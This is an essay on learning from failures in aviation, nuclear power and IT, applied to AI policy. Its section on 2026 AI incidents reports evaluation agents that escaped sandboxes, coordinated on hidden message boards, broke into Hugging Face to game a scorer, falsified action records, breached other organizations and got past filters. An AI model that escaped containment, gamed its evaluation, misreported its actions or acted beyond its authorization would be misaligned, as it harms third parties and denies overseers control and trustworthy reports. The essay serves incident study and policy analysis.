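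Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show a regulator that it meets safety standards. After a crash, investigators look for the cause, and regulators may change the standards. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows why both steps are necessary. The Comet passed its tests, but two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. Metal fatigue tore the fuselage open after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland had tested for fatigue too, but on a section that it had already stretched with a much higher pressure, which happened to make the metal last longer. The company discovered this flaw in its test only because planes crashed.

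A more recent example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators certified with software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the second, regulators around the world grounded the plane, in the United States for about 20 months, and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors. Boeing's tables to the end of 2025 list no other fatal accident in which a MAX was destroyed. The flaw that certification missed was corrected after investigation, but only after a second crash, which happened while the first was still being investigated. IATA's complaint about late accident investigations, mentioned in AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, is therefore serious.

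Nobody has measured how much of the long improvement each process accounts for. Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems and other technology, extensive training, and the work of regulators and investigators, but his study examined the trend, not its causes. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* emphasizes the new technology in each generation of aircraft. The oldest jets, which no longer fly commercially, had about 3 fatal accidents with the loss of the aircraft per million departures, compared with about 0.5 for all jets since 1959.

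Certifying aircraft is not enough to make flying safe, however. In 2018–22, a passenger boarding a flight in the countries with the worst safety records was 36.5 times as likely to die as one in the countries with the best, although airlines everywhere fly many of the same models. Part of that gap arises because the researchers used past safety records to group the countries.

The safety of individual flights has depended mostly on prevention, since little can be recovered after a plane breaks up. But the industry as a whole has relied on recovering from failures. After losing a plane, it could ground the others and fix them, because each loss was limited. Boeing counts 30,434 deaths on board in 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959, an average of about 47 per accident. The industry learned from accidents that killed a great many people, but no single accident endangered the industry, let alone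 society. This limit applies only to accidents, since the hijackers of September 11, 2001 used four airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people.

The same figures allow a rough test of Wildavsky's prediction that heavy prevention makes the remaining accidents more catastrophic, and in aviation, at least, it has not done so. In 2016–25, 31 fatal accidents killed 1,115 people on board, an average of about 36 per accident. Boeing leaves out Air India Flight 171, which killed 241 people on board in 2025, because an international study group had not yet classified the cause. Including it raises the average to about 42, which is still below the average since 1959.

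### Nuclear power

Regulators and manufacturers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how dangerous a reactor is. Analysts list the combinations of failures that could damage the core, estimate the probability of each failure, and combine these probabilities. Core damage means the fuel is damaged badly enough that material released from it could significantly affect public health if it escaped.

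The method gives low probabilities because an accident requires several systems to fail at once. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) describes a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, because each of three subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the subsystems fail independently. In 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima plant in Japan. If each generator had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

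By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for a combined 15,247 years. Raju counts eight reactors with core damage in that time: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima, and three less well-known ones in France and East Germany. That is one per 1,906 years of operation, while the manufacturers of three new designs predicted one per million years or more.

These designs had hardly operated, so their makers could reply that the accident record covers older reactors. Raju checked whether steadily improving safety could reconcile the makers' risk estimates with that record and found this virtually impossible. A fairer comparison uses risk assessments of reactors that were already running, which the US nuclear regulator's staff collected in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016).

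| | Reactor-years per core-damage accident |
|---|---|
| Makers' predictions for three new designs (Raju) | 1.4 million to 10 million |
| Risk assessments of operating American plants (Siu and colleagues) | 10,000 to 250,000, with a mean rate of one in 20,000 |
| American record (Siu and colleagues) | 3,840, from one accident |
| World record to 2012 (Raju) | 1,906, from eight accidents |

At one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in the 3,840 American reactor-years was about 17 percent, so Three Mile Island is weak evidence against the American assessments. At the same rate, fewer than one accident would be expected worldwide by 2012, but there were eight. Even if the three at Fukushima count as one, the total is six, and the chance of that many would be only about one in 7,000.

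Siu and colleagues reply that the world figure treats all reactors as alike and ignores what has changed since each accident. They are right that Chernobyl is poor evidence about a reactor in Ohio. But after any accident, an industry can truthfully say that its plants have since changed. If that were always enough of an answer, no accident record could count against an assessment.

They also concede that published uncertainty ranges usually leave out mistakes in the models and failures nobody thought of. Analysts have good data on individual components, whose failure rates generally match operating experience. The weak point, as with the student programmers, is estimating how often components fail together. Operating experience will not fill this gap soon, because the world adds only about 450 reactor-years annually, according to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety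 of nuclear reactors?* Establishing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one accident per 20,000 reactor-years would take 60,000 reactor-years without an accident, or more than 130 years.

The three best-known nuclear power accidents each led to safety changes. After Three Mile Island, companies improved how they ran reactors and trained operators, according to Planète Énergies' *The Major Challenges of Nuclear Energy*. After Chernobyl, engineers modified the remaining reactors of that type, whose control rods could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down. Operators from many countries also set up an association to inspect each other's plants. After Fukushima, American companies bought portable pumps and generators and stored them where a single flood or earthquake was unlikely to destroy them all. The changes after Three Mile Island and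 Chernobyl were mainly meant to prevent accidents, while the portable equipment is meant to limit an accident that has already begun.

Prevention failed at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the barriers meant to limit the damage determined how bad each accident was. Three Mile Island released only about 0.55 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine because a strong containment building surrounded the reactor. Chernobyl had no such building and released 1.2 million terabecquerels, about two million times as much. Fukushima's containment was partly effective, and about 130,000 terabecquerels escaped. There was also more time to act at Fukushima, where people began to leave after 6 hours and the first release came after about 15. At Chernobyl, the release began almost at once and the evacuation started ten and a half hours later.

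Losses from nuclear accidents have been limited, but less clearly than in aviation. No accident threatened a whole country's survival. However, the Japanese government evacuated about 120,000 people after the Fukushima accident, and part of the area around Chernobyl remains closed four decades later. The people who lived there suffered an irreversible loss, even though the industry and the rest of society recovered.

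### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its Falcon software. Falcon works deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and the file made it read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed the whole machine. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage* reports Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million crashed devices. This was under 1 percent of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines around the world. Delta Air Lines alone claimed to have lost $500 million, according to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*.

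The hospitals and airlines failed on the same day only because they shared a supplier. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*. The diversity of the world's computers therefore limited the damage, but only for organizations that used a mix of systems for the same job. An airline whose check-in desks all ran Windows and Falcon was not protected by other organizations' Macs. Companies had installed Falcon, the common cause of these failures, as a safeguard against failure.

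CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Recovery took much longer, because many machines crashed every time they restarted, before they could download the correction. Technicians often had to repair them one by one, and needed a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 percent of the affected software's usual connections were back after five days and about 99 percent after ten. These figures don't measure how long hospitals took to catch up on postponed appointments.

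Prevention failed because CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March and on an automatic check that let the bad file through. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the remedies, which include a check that stops the software from reading outside its permitted memory and a review by two outside firms. Sending the file to a few customers first would have been a simpler precaution. If 1 percent of the affected machines had received it and CrowdStrike had then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

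The loss was limited because the fault destroyed no hardware, technicians knew how to undo it, and nobody was trying to make it worse. An attacker with the same access might have erased the disks, and then organizations without separate backups could not have recovered in ten days or at all.

### Disasters that leave no record

Aviation had hundreds of fatal accidents to learn from as it improved, whereas the nuclear industry has had about ten serious ones. Nobody could study a disaster that killed all of humanity, so accident records can show that people learn from failures they survive, but not that they would have survived a worse one.

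The record can also mislead people about how likely such a disaster is. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this bias in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), and an earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), illustrates it with a simple model. Suppose a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some period, and kills everyone with probability Q if it does. Among the histories in which somebody survives to look back, the proportion that contain a catastrophe is

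P × (1 − Q) / (1 − P × Q).

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. Survivors would then have only about a 9 percent chance of finding such a catastrophe in their past. If they took that past as a fair sample, they would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5, and the factor grows without limit as the chance that the catastrophe kills everyone approaches 100 percent. If that chance is zero, there is no bias, so the effect does not distort the statistics on plane crashes or reactor accidents. It matters for dangers such as large asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. One speculative hypothesis is that the eruption of Toba, about 74,000 years ago, reduced humanity to around 1,000 people.

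Survival may itself be evidence about P. The chance of surviving would have been 55 percent if P were 50 percent and 99 percent if P were 1 percent, so being alive favours the lower figure. Philosophers disagree about whether people may reason this way when they could not have observed themselves not surviving. Even if they may, a long history of surviving asteroids is no evidence about a technology that did not exist for most of that history.

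Researchers can avoid the bias for some natural dangers. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Bostrom considered events that would destroy a whole planet, such as a change in the vacuum of space that spreads at the speed of light. If these were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before such an event could reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such events happen less than about once in a billion years. This reasoning depends on knowing when planets form throughout the universe, and there is no comparable population of civilizations from which to estimate how often an invention destroys its inventors.

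More ordinary selection also affects what people conclude from accident records. Writers often choose aviation as their example because it became so safe. Hydrogen passenger airships had accidents too, but people largely gave up on them after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937 instead of making them safe. Records may also be incomplete. Raju was surprised to find that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive list of core-damage accidents. Hospital staff often don't report errors because they fear blame.

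Near misses can partly make up for a shortage of accidents to study. The American nuclear regulator runs a programme that estimates the chance that each serious incident at a plant would have led to core damage. A hundred incidents, each with a one in a thousand chance, would add up to 0.1 expected accidents, and engineers could study them without waiting for an actual accident. This works only if people report the incidents and if smaller incidents come before disasters. The estimates also rely on a model of how each incident could have continued, and such models have underestimated how often safeguards fail together.

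## What AI incidents and pauses show

AI systems have a much shorter accident record than aircraft or reactors, but several incidents in 2026 are unusually well documented. In each, developers or evaluators were testing AI agents when the agents took unauthorized actions against real computer systems. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and work through a long task without a person directing each step. The known damage was limited, so the incidents resemble the near misses that engineers study at nuclear plants. Companies also interrupted some of their work in response, which is evidence about whether a developer can stop when something goes wrong.

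### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, now a commercial product, and the other was an experimental model for internal research. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI left out its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

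*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had left messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

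The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package service, then used passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online. They broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code in a single server process to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

After reading the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mostly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face had believed that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. The agents had already worked out how to generate any flag without solving the task, but they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's scorer did not check how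 an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Tasks from this group made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The message board also removed the independence between agents that OpenAI was relying on. If 1,200 agents work separately, each has to find its own way out of its sandbox. Once they can share what they find, they can all use a single discovery, and the failure of one sandbox becomes the failure of hundreds. The package service was partly a safeguard, since OpenAI used it to spare agents from having to contact public websites directly. Like CrowdStrike's software in 2024, it became a shared cause of the failures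 it was meant to prevent.

### Warnings and a repair that did not last

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents took control of the package service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on".

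The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. Responders then discovered the takeover, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board.

Holling distinguishes between how quickly a system returns to normal, which he calls engineering resilience, and how much disturbance it can withstand. OpenAI had engineering resilience, since it restored normal service within days, but the restored system could withstand only a little more than the old one. The leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the message board, even though colleagues had seen one in May.

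This is poor evidence that organizations learn from small failures before large ones arrive. The June takeover was the kind of small mistake that Wildavsky wanted people to learn from, because it harmed nobody outside the company. OpenAI did learn from it, but only about one flaw in one service, and the agents needed only a different flaw to succeed again. Cappelen and colleagues doubted that institutions could learn from one AI failure in time for the next, and OpenAI had three days to do so.

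An invented example shows why the decision of 27 June may have been hard, and why a company might get it wrong. Suppose stopping a test costs $100,000 and would prevent a breach that costs $10 million. Stopping is worthwhile if more than one such alert in 100 would otherwise lead to a breach. But if the company bears only a tenth of the cost of a breach and the victims bear the rest, stopping saves the company money only if more than one alert in ten would otherwise lead to a breach. OpenAI has since changed the default, and now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

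### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company found the break-in by using a language model to sort through security data. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data.

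OpenAI learned of its role in the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged agents that were misusing credentials inside OpenAI, though this activity had not contributed to the attack. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already done so because its attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might eventually have traced the attack themselves.

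OpenAI took 9 days, counting from 11 July, to connect its agents with the attack. It made the connection 12 days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, 23 days after the alert that staff decided not to act on, and nearly eight weeks after the first warning in May. Even 9 days is more than 16 times as long as the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's servers.

For four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, nobody knew who was responsible, including OpenAI. When the attacker is unknown, a victim or its government may retaliate against the wrong party. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A society can recover from the technical damage within days and still suffer from how people react to the attack.

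The response also shows a benefit of diversity among AI models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked much of the work. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

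GLM-5.2 was useful because it lacked the restriction that had made the other models useless for this job. This complicates the case against open-weight models. No company can block a request to these models, which makes them dangerous in some hands but made this one valuable to a defender. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Companies could reduce the problem by giving verified security teams broader access.

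### Anthropic's tests and a British one

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to review its past cybersecurity tests, and it found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a third-party test environment had been set up wrongly, which left the models connected to the internet. The models therefore did not have to escape the test environment. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation.

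The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on 4 August. Its researchers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and the model took unauthorized actions online. The institute reported no sandbox escape and no resulting real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

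The dates are clearest for the incidents at the two companies.

| Incident | Began | Who noticed | Contained | Those affected told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package service | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring on 27 June, and again on 5 July | 5–6 July, but agents found another route by 8 July | The service's developer, 6 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | By Hugging Face by 16 July; first steps by OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July |
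| Anthropic's three breaches | April (the earliest) | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic suspended its cyber tests on 23 July | 27 July |

Once Anthropic began to look, it found all three breaches within about a day and told the victims three days later. But the earliest breach had happened sometime in April, 85 to 114 days before Anthropic found it. Anthropic discovered failures it had missed for about three months because OpenAI, a competitor, had made its own failure public. This is a better example of learning from mistakes than OpenAI's repair in early July.

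The victims' defences were less reliable than the Hugging Face case suggests. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed the breaches. Of the four organizations in these two cases, at most two detected the intrusion themselves. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI tools for detecting attacks, so it is probably not typical of the organizations an agent might break into.

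### How much the setting mattered

In all these tests, evaluators had deliberately removed safeguards that customers' models normally have. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym again with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the same model can be much more dangerous in one setting than another.

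Reducing each agent's chance of escape a hundredfold may still not be enough when many agents are running. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of escaping, so about 100 would escape. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to 0.01 percent, the expected number of escapes falls to one, but the chance of at least one is still 63 percent if the agents act independently. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and an escaped agent could tell the others how it got out.

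OpenAI had used monitors of agents' written reasoning on many training runs, but not on these tests. It also says that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is harder to assess, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. Even if the monitor recognizes this attack in old records, it may miss an unfamiliar one.

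The setting was only part of the cause. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in, although many noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task. Others refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

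Anthropic likewise blamed both its security and its models. It said the models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models mistakenly believed they were in a simulation, which may excuse some of this conduct, but Anthropic evidently thought it did not excuse all of it. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." These cases give little support to the idea that safety can come entirely from better sandboxes or entirely from better models.

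### Why the damage stayed small

Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. It recovered within days, which supports the resilience view. But recovery was easier than it might have been, for reasons that had little to do with the defenders.

The agents had a narrow goal, and destroying Hugging Face's data would not have helped them reach it. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's investigation, noticed that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to its cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result. An attacker who wanted to cause damage would leave that setting off.

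The attack also faded partly on its own. Wijk and colleagues report that by the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers had identified. The agents had also found little that would help them fool the scorer. Hugging Face's countermeasures may have been enough to stop the attack anyway, but the incident doesn't show whether they were, because they were not tested against agents that kept running.

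Investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents left so much evidence, including plans they described openly in their written reasoning. The agents tried to falsify records of their actions, but mainly to deceive the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive people. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples were small, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in rewriting its past record.

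A more capable system might do this successfully, leaving the victim unsure which machines to rebuild or which credentials to replace. These incidents are therefore evidence that organizations can recover from persistent agents that are careless about permission and whose actions are fairly easy to follow. They provide much less evidence that organizations could recover from a system that hides its actions or tries to prevent people from regaining control.

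OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed but added that it "might be the last one we get". If so, a strategy of learning from recoverable failures has very little time left to work. Nobody can confirm this in advance, because the first of many small incidents would look the same as the only one before a disaster.

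### How reliable the reports are

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them. The companies had reasons to minimize their failures, but they also published many embarrassing facts, such as the decision not to stop the run on 27 June. Such admissions are fairly credible because they hurt the companies that make them. Claims that favour the companies, such as the hundredfold reduction, need independent testing.

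The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the closest thing to an outside check, and it explained why the agents attacked better than the first accounts did. The investigators accepted no payment, but they spent only six days in total at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, though they say they noted any removal important to their conclusions. Their agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat, so they did not assess why OpenAI needed nine days.

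Some incidents may also have gone undetected. Two of Anthropic's victims did not know that anyone had broken in, and probably would not have found out if Anthropic had not checked its records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which the large AI companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. Investigators who did not work for the airlines helped make flying safer, but AI has no established equivalent.

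### Pauses and restarts

After the attack, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the experimental model's family. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model that had led the attack, but on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. A company can stop a model only if it knows where every copy is, and OpenAI had difficulty tracking even copies that had never left its own computers.

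OpenAI then also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the announcement on 18 August. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

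Anthropic paused less of its work. Reuters reported on 31 August that the company had resumed external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after pausing them for several weeks, and had paused its internal tests only briefly. It also stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

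OpenAI soon paused again. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

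In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at least for a time. The company had planned to release it in October, but in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

These decisions show that a single company can pause despite competition. OpenAI says that the summer's work caused significant costs and delays, but the first pauses were short. In the earlier worked example, the company lost a benefit of 20 by waiting a year, so it would lose less than 1 by waiting two weeks. A company that accepts the smaller loss may still refuse to wait a year.

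The purpose of a pause matters as well as its length. If a company's own tests are attacking other people's computers, stopping the tests removes that danger, whatever its rivals do. If the danger is that somebody will build and release an uncontrollable model, one company's pause may only change who does it first. Most of the summer's pauses were of the first kind. They are good evidence that companies can interrupt work they believe is immediately dangerous, but weak evidence that a company would let a rival overtake it.

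### Pledges to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages the risks of more capable models, once included a pledge to stop development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

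This change fits the earlier model of a rival who may not wait, but the new condition is weak when two companies are nearly level. Neither then has a significant lead, so neither would have to stop. This is also when each has the most reason to fear that the other will get ahead.

Anthropic paused some of its work that summer anyway, so a company can stop without a binding pledge. But a pledge lets others predict what the company will do, and a rival that expects Anthropic to stop has less reason to hurry. If Anthropic decides on each pause separately, the rival learns of it only afterwards and cannot count on another.

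Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, cooperation across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

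Evaluators inside a company could shorten delays like the nine days in July and tell a rival whether a promised pause was really happening, but they would not themselves slow development. Neither chief executive promised to stop at a particular level of capability or to accept a particular delay, which are the commitments a company has the least reason to make alone.

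## What each view implies for AI policy

When one company pauses, its rivals can carry on, and models already released remain available. Governments therefore need policies for AI systems that no single developer controls. Some writers would concentrate on limiting who can build or obtain dangerous models. Others expect such limits to fail and would rather strengthen the hospitals, power grids and laboratories where the harm would occur.

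### Resilience before restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They want governments to rely mainly on resilience to deal with catastrophic risk and to reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Examples are licences to build models, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models.

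They think such limits are hard to enforce and dangerous to rely on. Governments could partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation because bombs need materials that are very hard to produce. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that nonproliferation "relies on a single chokepoint". If somebody steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the protection disappears, and a society that relied on it will have neglected its other defences.

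Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent comes from computer security. Fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs until it fails, have long found flaws on a scale that no person can match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping and search sites. The precedent is also imperfect because fuzzers only find flaws, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face also exploited them.

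Relying on one safeguard is dangerous, but that is no reason to leave it out. Suppose restrictions keep a capable model away from 90 percent of would-be attackers, and other defences stop 90 percent of the attacks by the rest. Then 1 percent of would-be attackers succeed, compared with 10 percent without the restrictions. The restrictions may still be too expensive or limit freedom too much, but that does not follow from their brittleness alone.

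The two approaches also overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials to stop biological attacks before they start, which Wildavsky would have called anticipation. They object mostly to prevention that acts on AI models.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and think three of them would help however AI develops. These include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early warning systems and incident reporting. The remaining group includes promoting competition by releasing open-weight models. They concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that changed course could stop only future releases, because it could not recall models that were already public.

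They accept this risk because they regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions, as speculative. They argue that a system has to prove itself on less important decisions before an organization lets it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

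The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the least careful organizations set the pace. Its example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. The company briefly took it down, then restored it. OpenAI likewise let a test continue after the security alert of June 2026, and shut the model down only after the attack on Hugging Face.

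The AI Futures Project also objects to giving speculative risks less weight. It compares doing so to early March 2020, when some people dismissed the danger of a Covid-19 pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. The group admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. The Covid-19 comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, but it doesn't show how much action to take.

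### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) want adaptation to complement restrictions, which they expect to become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI. They use "adaptation" to mean reducing the harm that an AI capability does once it has spread to a given extent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares this to climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also build flood defences.

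The paper divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. The post applies the division to an AI system that can send convincing phishing emails. Avoidance discourages people from misusing the system, for example by visibly prosecuting those who do. Defence keeps misuse from causing harm, for example with better spam filters. Remedy reduces the effects once a victim has lost a password, for example through insurance.

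A hypothetical example shows how these differ. Suppose phishing would cost $100 million a year if nobody acted against it. If prosecutions deter 30 percent of it and filters stop 80 percent of the rest, the loss falls to $14 million. If insurance then repays half of that, victims lose $7 million, and insurers and their customers bear the other $7 million. Remedies like insurance spread a loss without undoing it, and nobody can undo some losses, such as a death.

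The post also uses road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. The causes it mentions include changes to the car, such as seatbelts and airbags, and changes in the society around it, such as speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving. The example therefore supports working on both the technology and the society that uses it. It also shows how slowly a society may adapt, since cars had been killing people for decades before deaths began to fall.

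### The time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to people who expect advanced AI to make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new disease, and who conclude that governments must stop such capabilities from spreading. She thinks it is more realistic and less authoritarian to make good use of "adaptation buffers", which give society time to prepare. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner* explains that a buffer begins when somebody first demonstrates a capability, typically at high cost, and lasts until the capability is widely available.

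The length of the buffer depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. One of its charts, based on 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, shows a lag of about a year. Kapoor and Narayanan think the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities is at most a few months, but they count closed models that anyone can pay to use as publicly available. These are all estimates of general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could spread sooner or later than they suggest.

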